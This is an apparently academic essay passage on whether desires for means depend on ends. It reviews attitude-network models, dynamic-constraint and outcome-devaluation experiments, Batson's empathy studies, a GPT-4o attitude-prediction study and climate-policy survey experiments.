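In the gym survey, the correlations were 0.6 between health and exercise, 0.5 between exercise and membership, and 0.3 between health and membership. The partial correlation between health and membership is

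(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0,

so the network has no edge between them. It has an edge of about 0.54 between health and exercise, and one of about 0.42 between exercise and membership. With real data, researchers usually add a procedure called regularisation, which shrinks weak edges to zero so that fewer of them are due to chance.

Three measures of centrality describe a node's place in the network. Strength is the sum of the node's edge weights, ignoring minus signs. Closeness is high when the node has short paths to all the others, with a strong edge counting as a short distance. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. In the gym network, exercise scores highest on all three.

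Different causal explanations fit the gym survey equally well and produce this same network. In one, people want exercise and memberships because they want to be healthy. Health is then at the edge of the network and a means to it is in the middle, so centrality does not identify what people ultimately want.

An edge can also appear between two attitudes that don't influence each other. Suppose that caring about health and liking company are unrelated, but each makes people want to exercise and has a correlation of 0.5 with that desire. Among people who are equally keen on exercise, those who care less about health will tend to like company more, because their keenness must come from something else. The partial correlation between caring about health and liking company is therefore −0.33.

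*What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?* (Brandt, Sibley and Osborne, 2019) used this method on seven waves of a New Zealand survey, from 2009 to 2015. Each wave had about 4,400 to 18,300 participants and 23 to 40 relevant items. Some items were about policies, such as same-sex marriage or a flat tax. Others, which the researchers call symbolic, were about supporting a party or identifying as liberal, conservative, left-wing or right-wing.

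The symbolic items were more central on all three measures, by between 0.78 and 0.97 standard deviations on average. They were also closer to people's reported voting, environmental behaviour and attendance at places of worship. The two groups overlapped somewhat. For example, support for teaching the Māori language in primary schools was consistently more central than most other items.

Brandt and colleagues say the edges have no clear causal meaning, because each network comes from a single wave. Party support might be central because it shapes opinions on many policies, or because many opinions determine which party people support. They think the first is more likely, but their evidence for that direction comes from other researchers' experiments. They also say the networks summarise divisions between people rather than the structure of any one person's attitudes.

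### A theory of mutual influence

The Causal Attitude Network model makes the stronger claim that edges represent causal influence. It treats an attitude as a set of evaluations of one thing. An attitude to a presidential candidate might include judging him honest, feeling hopeful about him and voting for him. According to *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017), these evaluations influence each other in both directions. Someone may feel hopeful because she thinks the candidate is honest, and may also think he is honest because he makes her hopeful.

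The mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, score each evaluation x as +1 if the person has it and −1 if she does not. A combination of evaluations has an "energy",

H = −(the sum of τᵢxᵢ over all evaluations) − (the sum of ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all linked pairs),

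where τᵢ is a person's tendency to have an evaluation regardless of the others, and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two of them. The probability of the combination is

P = e^(−βH) / Z,

where β measures the pressure to be consistent and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Combinations with low energy are more likely, and energy is low when positively linked evaluations agree.

Suppose a voter has only two evaluations of a candidate, that he is honest and that he makes her hopeful. Let both values of τ be 0 and the link between them be 1. The two evaluations agree 88% of the time if β is 1 and 73% of the time if β is 0.5. With β at 1, convincing her that he is honest gives her an 88% chance of feeling hopeful, while convincing her that he is dishonest reduces it to 12%. Because the link is symmetric, the figures would be the same if a change in whether she felt hopeful affected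 her view of his honesty.

Dalege and colleagues use two supporters of Donald Trump, Alice and Bob, to explain why the strength of the links matters. Alice's judgments that Trump is competent, honest and charismatic are strongly linked, while Bob's are weakly linked. If both learn of a mistake that makes Trump look less competent, Bob can lower his opinion of Trump's competence and keep his other judgments. Alice must either revise several judgments or reject the news, and the stronger her links, the more likely she is to reject it.

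If the link between the two desires were symmetric, anything that made Miriam stop wanting the vaccination would also put pressure on her to mind flu less. But if she wants the vaccination as a means to avoiding flu, she can stop wanting a useless vaccine and still mind flu as much as before. People may sometimes decide that something they cannot prevent is not so bad. When they do, they are reducing a conflict between their attitudes rather than working out what would serve an end.

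Another difference concerns pros and cons. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024), which presents a later theory, counts it as inconsistent to believe that vaccines are effective but dangerous, because the two beliefs support opposite decisions. Someone choosing a means can hold both comfortably. Miriam thinks the vaccination would protect her but make her arm sore, so she subtracts the drawback from the benefit.

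One could add means-end beliefs to the network as nodes, but links between pairs of nodes would not be enough. In the second version of the carbon tax example, people's hopes for the climate and their beliefs about the tax predicted their attitude only in combination. An Ising model fitted to that survey would have no edges, even though hopes and beliefs together predict the attitude perfectly. The model would need an extra term for how hopes and beliefs combine.

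### Testing the model with elections

The Causal Attitude Network model makes causal claims, but researchers have usually tested it with correlations. Surveys about presidential candidates have thousands of respondents, while experiments are difficult because it is hard to change someone's view of a candidate's honesty without also affecting her other views of him. The study of voting decisions used surveys of 16,988 participants from American presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. For each of 20 candidacies, the researchers built a network of ten beliefs and feelings, using ordinary correlations as the edges.

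The model implies that tightly connected attitudes should predict votes better, and they did. Across the 20 networks, the average path length between nodes, which is shorter in tightly connected networks, had a correlation of −0.95 with how well people's evaluations predicted their votes. More central evaluations also predicted votes better, with a correlation of 0.70. Dalege and colleagues then forecast how strongly each evaluation would correlate with the vote in one election, using its centrality and the pattern in the other elections. Their forecasts were typically off by 0.06, compared with 0.09 when the forecast was the same evaluation's average correlation with the vote in other elections.

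In the other 2017 study, on attitude strength, Dalege and colleagues grouped voters by their interest in the campaign. They found that more interested voters had more tightly connected attitudes, and that these attitudes were more stable and better at predicting votes.

These predictions are impressive, but a theory without mutual influence makes them too. Suppose each voter has one overall opinion of a candidate, which affects all her answers and her vote, and the answers do not affect each other. Suppose also that this opinion correlates at 0.9 with calling him a strong leader, 0.5 with calling him knowledgeable, and 0.8 with voting for him. Leadership then correlates with the vote at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and knowledge at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Leadership also correlates more strongly with all the other answers, so it is more central. If everyone's answers reflected their overall opinions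 more closely, the network would be more tightly connected and would predict votes better.

To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to change one evaluation and see whether the others changed. If an overall opinion caused them all, convincing voters that a candidate was knowledgeable would not make them more hopeful unless it also changed their overall opinion of him.

### Changing one attitude and measuring others

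Experiments on dynamic constraint try to make such changes, usually in attitudes to different political issues. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, explain what these experiments can establish. The researcher gives randomly chosen people information that bears directly on one issue but not on a second. If only the first attitude changes, there is no sign of dynamic constraint. If both change, the result is ambiguous, because the information might have affected the second attitude directly.

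In Coppock and Green's own experiments with members of the public and political elites, changing one attitude had little or no effect on attitudes to related issues. This was true even of the elites, whose attitudes were already more consistent across issues. If changes do not spread, it is unclear how the elites came to have such consistent attitudes. Coppock and Green suggest that the consistency may come from other people criticising them for inconsistency, and report an experiment in which such criticism seemed to make people's views more consistent. They also mention an exception from earlier research by Broockman and Kalla, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights affected opinions on gay rights too.

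Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, tested whether a network of attitudes could predict where changes would spread. In two experiments with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, they measured participants' attitudes, estimated a network for each sample, and registered their predictions in advance. Later they randomly assigned participants to receive no persuasive message or a message about one issue (terrorism or banking in the first experiment, crime or banking in the second).

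The messages changed the attitudes they targeted and some others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more. This is the best evidence that correlations across people contain some information about how attitudes will change within a person. But the effects were small. In his interview with Grossmann, Brandt described them as secondary effects of persuasion that was not very powerful.

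Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also found that changes in the target attitude generally accounted for changes in the others. Coppock and Green warn that such analyses rest on unverifiable assumptions. For example, a message about crime might also make people think about policing and gun control. Attitudes to those issues would probably be close to attitudes to crime in the network, so they would change most even if attitudes had no effect on each other.

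In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, Keskintürk (2025) considers whether changes fail to spread because people do not notice the connections. He assumes that inconsistency between two beliefs is uncomfortable, but that searching one's mind for it takes effort. People search only if

λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck,

where ρᵢ and ρⱼ are the two beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, k is the effort of searching, and c is lower when something points out the connection. If λ is 1 and the beliefs differ by 0.4, the discomfort is 0.16. When the effort is 0.3, the person does not search. A hint that halves the effort to 0.15 is just enough to make her search.

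He tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,414 Americans. Two groups saw a graph about rising income inequality, and two saw an animation about social mobility, the ability to move up or down the economic ladder. One group in each pair also read that some experts think the two issues may be linked. A fifth group served as a control, and the control version of the graph showed the same data on a different scale.

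The information changed beliefs about the issue it concerned, but had no detectable effect on beliefs about the other issue, with or without the hint. With the hint, the estimates were in the expected direction and too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The changes in beliefs about inequality and mobility did not carry over to economic preferences either. Keskintürk posted the results on his website and decided not to submit them to a journal. He says he knows at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and that most such trials go unpublished. If so, the published studies may make dynamic constraint look more common than it is.

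His results do not necessarily contradict those of Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt. Their experiments were larger and compared near and distant attitudes, so they could detect small effects that his might have missed. Also, people learned from his hint that inequality and mobility were linked, which Converse would call knowing what goes with what, but they learned very little about how or why.

None of these results shows that people's desires for means are independent of their ends. Two policies can correlate because people want both for the sake of the same end. For example, people who worry about the climate may favour both a carbon tax and subsidies for wind power. If a message convinces them that the tax would not reduce emissions, they have no reason to turn against wind power, and may even want it more. A theory of instrumental desire therefore predicts that some changes will not spread,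 even between strongly correlated attitudes. (Experiments that change the end itself, or a belief about the means, are a better test of that theory.)

### One person's network

If networks based on surveys describe divisions between people, researchers need another way to study the connections in one person's mind. In Brandt's conceptual similarity task, participants judge these connections directly. They imagine supporting one thing, such as gun control, and rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to support another, such as abortion rights. Researchers then build a separate network for each person from that person's ratings of many pairs.

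*Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, reports four studies that used the task with 387, 389, 598 and 1,156 Americans. On average, attitudes to the Democratic and Republican parties were more central than attitudes to policies, as in New Zealand, although the difference was not statistically significant in one study. But for about a third of participants, the most central item was something other than a party. In two participants' networks that the paper shows as examples, many issues are linked to the Democratic Party in one and to equality in the other. A single network for the whole population would hide this difference.

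In the two studies that followed people for a week or longer, attitudes that were more central in a person's network were more stable. The results were mixed on whether people with more tightly connected networks had more stable attitudes overall. Cassario and Brandt say they did not test the assumption that connected attitudes influence each other.

The task's questions are about what goes together, so people could answer them using what they know about politics. In the first three studies, some participants rated their own connections and others rated those of an unspecified person, and the measure seemed equally valid either way. Brandt told Grossmann that the ratings probably mix people's own connections with their observations of the world. He doesn't see this as a problem, because he thinks people learn many of their connections by observation.

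He described an experiment in which participants who knew nothing about a farm subsidy policy learned that one of the parties supported it. They then saw the policy as connected with that party and with almost all the other issues in the study. Nothing they learned explained how farm subsidies would affect those issues, so the connections they formed were probably not means-end beliefs.

Researchers could use the task to learn more about direction than they have so far. Someone who wants a carbon tax only to protect the climate might say that, if she supported the tax, she would almost certainly support climate protection. She might be less sure of the reverse, because there are other ways to protect the climate. The first three studies asked about each pair in both orders, but the fourth used only one order because the ratings for the two were highly correlated. Ratings can be highly correlated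 even if they are consistently higher in one order, so the differences might still be worth examining.

### Language models and human attitudes

People write about which attitudes go together, so a language model trained on enough text might learn the pattern. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They asked 376 American adults how strongly they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of topics. Some very different attitudes were correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns were bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58.

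The researchers then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement, such as "strongly agree", and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and all five possible answers, then calculated the correlations that the predictions implied. These correlated at 0.77 with the correlations in the survey. The figure was still 0.72 when they used only pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings, so the model was not simply matching similar statements.

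GPT-4o's correlations were much too strong, with many close to −1 or 1. This may be partly because of the method. Suppose the model is given each of the five possible answers to one statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and predicts answers of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 to another statement on a five-point scale. These predictions stay close to the middle, but their correlation with the given answers is 0.89. Real people who give the same answer to one statement vary in their answers to the next, which weakens the correlation, whereas the model gave only one prediction for each answer.

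In a second test, GPT-4o predicted individual participants' answers from three or eight of their other answers. Given the eight statements closest in meaning to the target, it chose the exact answer out of five options 45.2% of the time. Statistical models that Ma and Powell trained on the survey itself were right 49.6% of the time, and the chance rate was 29.4%. GPT-4o's improvement over chance was therefore more than three-quarters of the trained models' improvement, even though it hadn't learned the pattern from the survey. With eight dissimilar statements, GPT-4o was right 41.9% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the trained models. Newer language models may do better, but the trained models' results suggest that these answers leave a lot about a person uncertain.

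Success on such tests shows that a program has learned a good deal about which attitudes go together, but not whether it has learned why. A program could reproduce every correlation exactly while relying on any of the explanations that fit them. It might also have learned people's reasons, since people write about those too, but a test of associations alone would not reveal this. To find out, one would have to ask the program what a particular person would think after learning, say, that a policy she favoured did not work.

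### When the source of a correlation changes

Correlations predict attitudes best while whatever produced the correlations stays the same. A campaign can use them to identify likely supporters and, to some extent, to predict where the small side effects of a persuasive message will appear. But which attitudes go together can change. Converse notes that in his time the American temperance movement, which opposed alcohol, seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right. About 80 years earlier, it had important alliances with the urban left, and its supporters defended those alliances equally well with arguments from temperance. Correlations from either period would have predicted attitudes in the other poorly.

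They can also fail when the general pattern stays the same but people have different reasons. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both support a party and its plan for a carbon tax. Ruth favours the tax because her party does, while Daniel favours the party because he thinks its tax would protect the climate. If the party turns against the tax, Ruth is likely to turn against it too, while Daniel is likely to think less of the party. Converse used a similar case to define his own idea of centrality, in which the more central of two conflicting attitudes is the one that stays the same. By this definition, the party is more central for Ruth and the tax is more central for Daniel.

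Before the party changed its position, the two could have given the same answers to every question about what they supported. They could even have given the same ratings in Brandt's task, since both thought supporting the party and supporting the tax went together.

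## Experiments that change the end or the belief about the means

Ruth and Daniel gave the same answers about the carbon tax until their party turned against it, and only their reactions showed that they had different reasons. Instead of waiting for such an event, researchers can try to change one thing a person wants or believes and see which of her other desires change with it. If Miriam wants the vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, she should want it less if she stops caring about avoiding flu, stops believing that the vaccine works, or finds an easier way to avoid flu.

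### Three versions of one test

| Change | Prediction if Miriam wants the vaccination to avoid flu | Result that would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Flu stops mattering to her | She loses interest in the vaccination | She wants it as much as before |
| She learns that the vaccine does not work | She loses interest in it but still minds flu | She wants it as much as before |
| A nasal spray gives her the same protection at home | She uses the spray and then has no wish for the vaccination | She still goes out of her way to have the vaccination |

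The predictions follow from the earlier calculation, in which the vaccination was worth 15 because it reduced the risk of flu, worth −100, from 0.20 to 0.05. If flu stops mattering, its value becomes 0. If the vaccine is useless, vaccination leaves the risk at 0.20, and if she has used the spray, it leaves the risk at 0.05. The vaccination is worth nothing in all three cases.

If Miriam's desire weakens but does not disappear, avoiding flu was probably one of her reasons and she has others. If her desire stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because her employer's bonus might have replaced her old reason, or she might not have believed the news about the vaccine. The researcher therefore has to check that the experiment changed the belief or desire it was meant to change. A comparison group whose members lose interest in something vaccination would not have helped them get also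 helps, because bad news of any kind might make people less keen on everything for a while.

### Rats that lose their taste for a reward

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used a version of this test called outcome devaluation, in which an animal learns to work for a food and the researcher then makes the food unattractive. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whatever they did. The researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and the others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats could next press the lever, those that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others.

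The free food served as the comparison. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike one of the foods, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the final test, so the rats could not learn afresh that pressing it now led to something nasty. They seem instead to have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used results like these in 1990 to propose two criteria for saying that an animal acts on a desire and a belief. The action must depend on how much the animal values the outcome and on whether the action brings the outcome about. An experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986 illustrates why the second criterion matters. He made a food bowl move away from chicks faster than they approached it, and towards them if they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the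 bowl. They plainly wanted the food, but their chasing did not seem to depend on a belief that it would get them the food.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised this proposal. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied in *Folk psychology won't go away* that their approach did not assume that one experiment could definitively refute a claim about an animal's desires. They wrote that they had stressed the practical value of their criteria rather than their logical force, because a defender of the claim can always keep it by revising some background assumption.

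Sometimes the background assumption is wrong. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it after he had fed them well, unless they had already eaten that food when they were not hungry. Rats seem to have to learn that a food is worth less to them when they are not hungry. Someone who saw only that they kept pressing might wrongly conclude that they were not doing it for the food.

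### When repetition makes an action insensitive to its outcome

In a later study, Adams rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500 before making them dislike the food. The first group pressed less afterwards, but the second kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. According to the usual explanation, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), repetition gradually transfers control of the action from a goal-directed system to a habit system, in which the surroundings trigger the press directly, regardless of the food's current value.

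A rat like this does not pass the test, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it wants to press the lever for its own sake. It may have no desire to press at all. Outcome devaluation measures what animals do, and people too sometimes do things out of habit that they do not want to do, such as driving towards their old office after changing jobs. (A means can also become something a person wants for itself, which is a different change.)

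Researchers have not always replicated the effect of repetition in rats, according to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022). In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some, even after at least 100 training sessions. With further training, some rats became less sensitive to the alcohol's value, while others became more sensitive or stayed about the same.

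The effect has been much harder to find in humans. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days did not. De Wit and colleagues failed to find such an effect in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either six or 99 training trials. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that side.

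De Wit and colleagues describe this as devaluing the shock, but the students presumably disliked shocks as much as before. They had learned that one wrist was safe whether or not they pressed the pedal, which is more like giving Miriam the nasal spray than making her indifferent to flu. Giving her the spray and making her indifferent would both remove her reason for acting, but they test different parts of the explanation.

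Two other groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. They suggested that the task produced habits so readily that most people had formed one after a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, and all of the participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings on the spot. Pool's and Gera's groups had checked that average liking for the snack fell, but an average can fall while some people like it as much as before.

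Vázquez-Millán and colleagues ran a similar experiment with money and devalued one of the rewards by turning it into a loss. Of the 107 students in their analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training did not make students more likely to persist. Using a statistical procedure, the researchers classed 71 of the 107 as clearly sensitive to the change, including 77% of those with three days of training and 56% of those with one. Students who still rated the devalued reward relatively highly changed their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32 between the two measures. The researchers found weaker correlations of the same kind, 0.20 and 0.28, when they reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data.

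These correlations are modest and come from analyses the researchers had not preregistered, so failed devaluation may not account for everyone who kept pressing. But they show how easily a failed manipulation can be mistaken for a failed prediction. If someone still wants the snack, a theory of instrumental desire predicts that she will keep pressing for it. The scoring could also mislead, because it classed some students as insensitive who never pressed for the devalued reward in the final test but had hardly pressed for it before either.

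Researchers have also changed whether an action helps to get the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, 50 students could press a key once a second. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time. The students had practised one key in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. Their rate of pressing fell from 90% to 38% for the first key and from 88% to 36% for the second, so four times as much practice made no noticeable difference.

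The large fall suggests the students' pressing depended on what they thought it achieved. But they did not all notice the change. Molinero and colleagues asked them to rate the effect of pressing from −100 (it prevented the reward) to 100 (it produced the reward). In the test, the average ratings for the two keys were −26 and −29, and individual ratings varied widely. Some of the students who kept pressing may have thought it still worked.

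Habits do appear in people under some conditions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a study by Hardwick and others in which people with four days of practice made more habitual errors than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to respond. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a mobile phone game and found that more training made people less sensitive to a reward's value. However, the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practiced more. When people have time to think, their actions usually follow the value of the outcome, at least over the few days that most of these experiments last.

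### Carlson's experiment on housing

Supporting a policy is very different from pressing a key. In 1956, Rosenberg showed that students favoured policies they thought would serve their goals, but he did not try to change their beliefs. The psychologist Earl Carlson did so in *Attitude Change through Modification of Attitude Structure*, published the same year.

Carlson measured students' attitudes to a policy of allowing Black Americans to move into white neighbourhoods, and their beliefs about whether it would help or hinder several things that people value, such as American prestige abroad, the protection of property values, and equal opportunity for personal development. He then tried to convince them that the policy would serve these ends. Afterwards, they tended to see the policy as more useful and to favour it more. Attitudes changed mainly among students whose original views were moderate,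 and changed little among those with extreme views.

If a student already cared about American prestige, a new belief about housing could give her a new reason to favour integration, so Carlson did not need to persuade anyone to care more about prestige. The students with extreme views are weaker evidence against this explanation than they might seem, because strong supporters had little room to become more favourable, and strong opponents may have rejected the arguments or had objections that the arguments did not address.

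A more serious limitation is that Carlson's arguments all made the policy look good. The students might have formed a better general impression of it, or worked out which answers he hoped for, and so given more favourable answers to all his questions. Researchers could check for this using the formula, by which the change in a person's attitude should equal the change in her belief multiplied by how much she cares about the end. Convincing people that integration would raise American prestige should therefore affect only those who care about prestige, whereas a better general impression should also affect those who do not.

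### An easier way to stop feeling distressed

People who help someone who is suffering might want that person to feel better, or they might want to stop feeling upset themselves and help only as a means to that. Since helping usually achieves both, we can't tell which they wanted by watching them help. The psychologist Daniel Batson saw that walking away would often be an easier means of ending one's own distress, but would do nothing for the other person.

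Batson and four colleagues tested this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). In their first experiment, 44 female students each watched what they thought was a live broadcast of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and the shocks were not real. Elaine appeared to be suffering, and said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her afraid of shocks. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

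Half of the students believed that if they refused, they would have to watch the rest of the shocks. The other half believed they could leave, since they had already watched as many as they needed to. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers led half of each group to believe that Elaine's values and interests were similar to their own. Each of the four groups had 11 students, and the table gives the proportion who agreed to take Elaine's place.

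| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most students helped if they would otherwise have to watch her suffer, but only two of the 11 helped if they could leave, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. When Elaine seemed similar, the chance to leave did not reduce helping. If those students had wanted only to stop watching her suffer, fewer of them should have helped when they could leave.

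The groups were very small. Even if the opportunity to leave had no effect, a difference as large as that between two and seven out of 11 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, although the contrast between the group in which two helped and the other three groups is much clearer. A second experiment, with 12 students in each group, found a similar pattern. The researchers gave the students a placebo and described its supposed side effects, so that some attributed their distress to the pill and others attributed their warm, sympathetic feelings to it. Among those who thought Elaine had mainly made them distressed, 33% helped when they could leave and 75% when they could not. Among those who thought they mainly felt sympathy for her, the figures were 83% and 58%.

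### Other selfish ends

These results count against one selfish explanation, but leaving serves only some selfish ends. A student who leaves may feel guilty and cannot feel proud of having helped. In the dispute that followed, psychologists proposed several such ends and looked for ways to test each one.

One objection is that people can leave a room and go on thinking about the person in it. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested this in *Altruism or Psychological Escape*. Participants heard about a student in difficulty, and some believed a memory procedure would soon make them forget her. Those who felt a lot of empathy were still willing to help. If they had wanted only to stop thinking about her, they could have waited for the procedure to work.

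Batson and colleagues published five studies of guilt and pride in 1988. They made refusing less shameful for some participants by giving them a good excuse, such as that most other people had refused. The excuse reduced helping among people with little empathy much more than among those with a lot. In another of the studies, the other person's problem disappeared before some participants could help. Empathetic participants were about as pleased by this as by solving the problem themselves, although someone who wanted the pride of helping should have been disappointed.

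Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that participants would believe helping could not improve it. This changed the belief about the means instead of offering an easier means. Empathetic participants helped less, as Cialdini's explanation implied. But David Schroeder and colleagues (1988) found little support for this explanation in a similar experiment. Batson and colleagues (1989) then led participants to expect that something else would soon improve their mood, and those who felt a lot of empathy still helped.

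In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues suggested instead that empathy makes people feel partly one with the other person. Helping her would then be a way of helping themselves. In their data, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once they statistically controlled for this sense of oneness. Batson and colleagues replied with experiments in which oneness did not seem to explain the effect of empathy. It is also unclear whether the suggestion is egoistic, since a person can feel very close to somebody and still know that the pain is the other person's.

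The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that Batson's experiments do not rule out egoism, because a defender can propose a selfish end the experiments did not test. The egoist could also say that people want several things at once, so someone with an excuse not to help might still help to feel proud, and someone who cannot feel proud might help to avoid guilt. This is possible, and it is the same problem as Miriam's bonus taking over when she stops minding flu. But the egoist also has to explain why empathy makes people want each of these things so much more, and the explanation becomes less plausible as the list of ends grows. Batson's experiments are fairly good evidence against the selfish ends they tested, and weaker evidence that people had no selfish end.

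### What a climate policy is for

Experiments on policy support can be much larger than Batson's. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 20 countries. According to the July 2024 manuscript, their main sample had 40,680 respondents, and at least three-quarters of those in each country agreed that climate change was an important problem. They agreed much less about what to do. In the high-income countries, 67% supported subsidies for low-carbon technologies, but only 37% supported a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to people in equal cash payments.

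Dechezleprêtre and colleagues asked in detail about the carbon tax, a ban on combustion-engine cars, and a programme of green infrastructure. People's beliefs and personal characteristics together accounted for 70% of the variation in support, compared with 17% for personal characteristics alone. Beliefs about whether the policies would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for 24%, the belief that one's own household would lose money for 15%, and the belief that poor people would lose for 8%. Worry about the consequences of climate change accounted for only about 4%. Worry may still have been important, because most people were already worried, and an end that nearly everyone shares cannot explain much of the variation in support.

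To test for causal effects, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One watched no video, one watched a two-to-three-minute video about the effects of climate change in their country, one watched a five-minute video about how the three policies work, and one watched both videos. The policy video mentioned drawbacks, such as the higher price of electric cars, as well as benefits. It also explained that poorer people would on average receive more in cash payments than they paid in carbon tax.

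The video about policies increased support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. In Germany, 27% of those who saw no video supported the tax, and the video raised support by about 15 percentage points. The video about climate impacts made people more worried and more willing to sign a petition, change their own behaviour and give money to a reforestation charity, but it had little effect on their support for the policies.

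A theory of instrumental desire predicts only a small effect here, even though people who care more about the climate should want the means to protect it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman rates the harm from climate change at −100 and thinks the tax would prevent 2% of it. The tax is then worth 2 to her. If a video makes her rate the harm at −110, the tax is worth 2.2. If the other video instead convinces her that the tax would prevent 4%, it is worth 4. Someone who already cares a lot but doubts that a policy works has much more room to change her mind about the policy than to care more.

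With the same numbers, seeing both videos should raise the value of the tax by 2.4, to 4.4, slightly more than the 2.2 from adding the two separate effects. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the effect of both was roughly the sum. A difference this small would be hard to detect even in a very large survey, so the result does not show whether people combine ends and beliefs by multiplying them.

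Experiments on inequality have produced a similar contrast. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton, Saez and Stantcheva gave Americans information about income inequality. This strongly affected how serious a problem they thought inequality was, but only slightly affected most of their opinions about taxes and benefits. The exception was support for the estate tax, which more than doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. The researchers attribute the small effects partly to low trust in government and partly to people not connecting their concerns with the policies meant to address them.

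Explaining how a policy works does not always increase support for it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study by Mildenberger and others in Canada and Switzerland, which return some carbon tax revenue to the public. People in both countries underestimated the payments. Telling them the true amount had very little effect on support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters.

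### One video, several beliefs

The video about policies changed people's beliefs about emissions, their own finances and the effect on poorer households. For example, the share who thought poor people would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30% to 47%. People also became more confident that the world could reach net-zero emissions. Someone who came to support the tax might want it for the climate, for poor people or for the cash. The experiment shows that explaining the policy increased support, but not which of these ends the new supporters wanted.

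Showing different people different parts of the video would help, though facts about one effect can still change beliefs about another. Someone who hears that a tax will give money to poor families may decide that the government designed it carefully, and so become more confident that it will reduce emissions. The same difficulty affects research on empathy. In many studies, researchers ask some participants to imagine how a person in need feels and others to remain objective. In a meta-analysis of these studies, William McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) found that asking participants to imagine the person's feelings made little difference compared with giving no instructions, while asking them to remain objective reduced empathy. Researchers who thought they were increasing empathy in the first group may mostly have been reducing it in the second.

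Participants may also try to please the researcher. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues have some evidence against this. The video about policies increased support for related measures, such as a tax on flying, but not for unrelated ones, such as compulsory home insulation, and it did not make people more willing to change their own behaviour. People who only wanted to sound green would probably have given greener answers to all of these questions.

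People who support a policy may also adjust their beliefs about it to match. The correlation between calling a policy fair and supporting it was 0.89, so high that the two questions may largely measure the same thing. In an additional survey of 1,000 Americans, the researchers paid people for correct answers about climate change and the policies' effects, and the correlations between beliefs and support did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that people were misreporting their beliefs, but someone who had sincerely adopted a convenient belief would give the same answer with or without the payment.

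### Why measuring the belief is not enough

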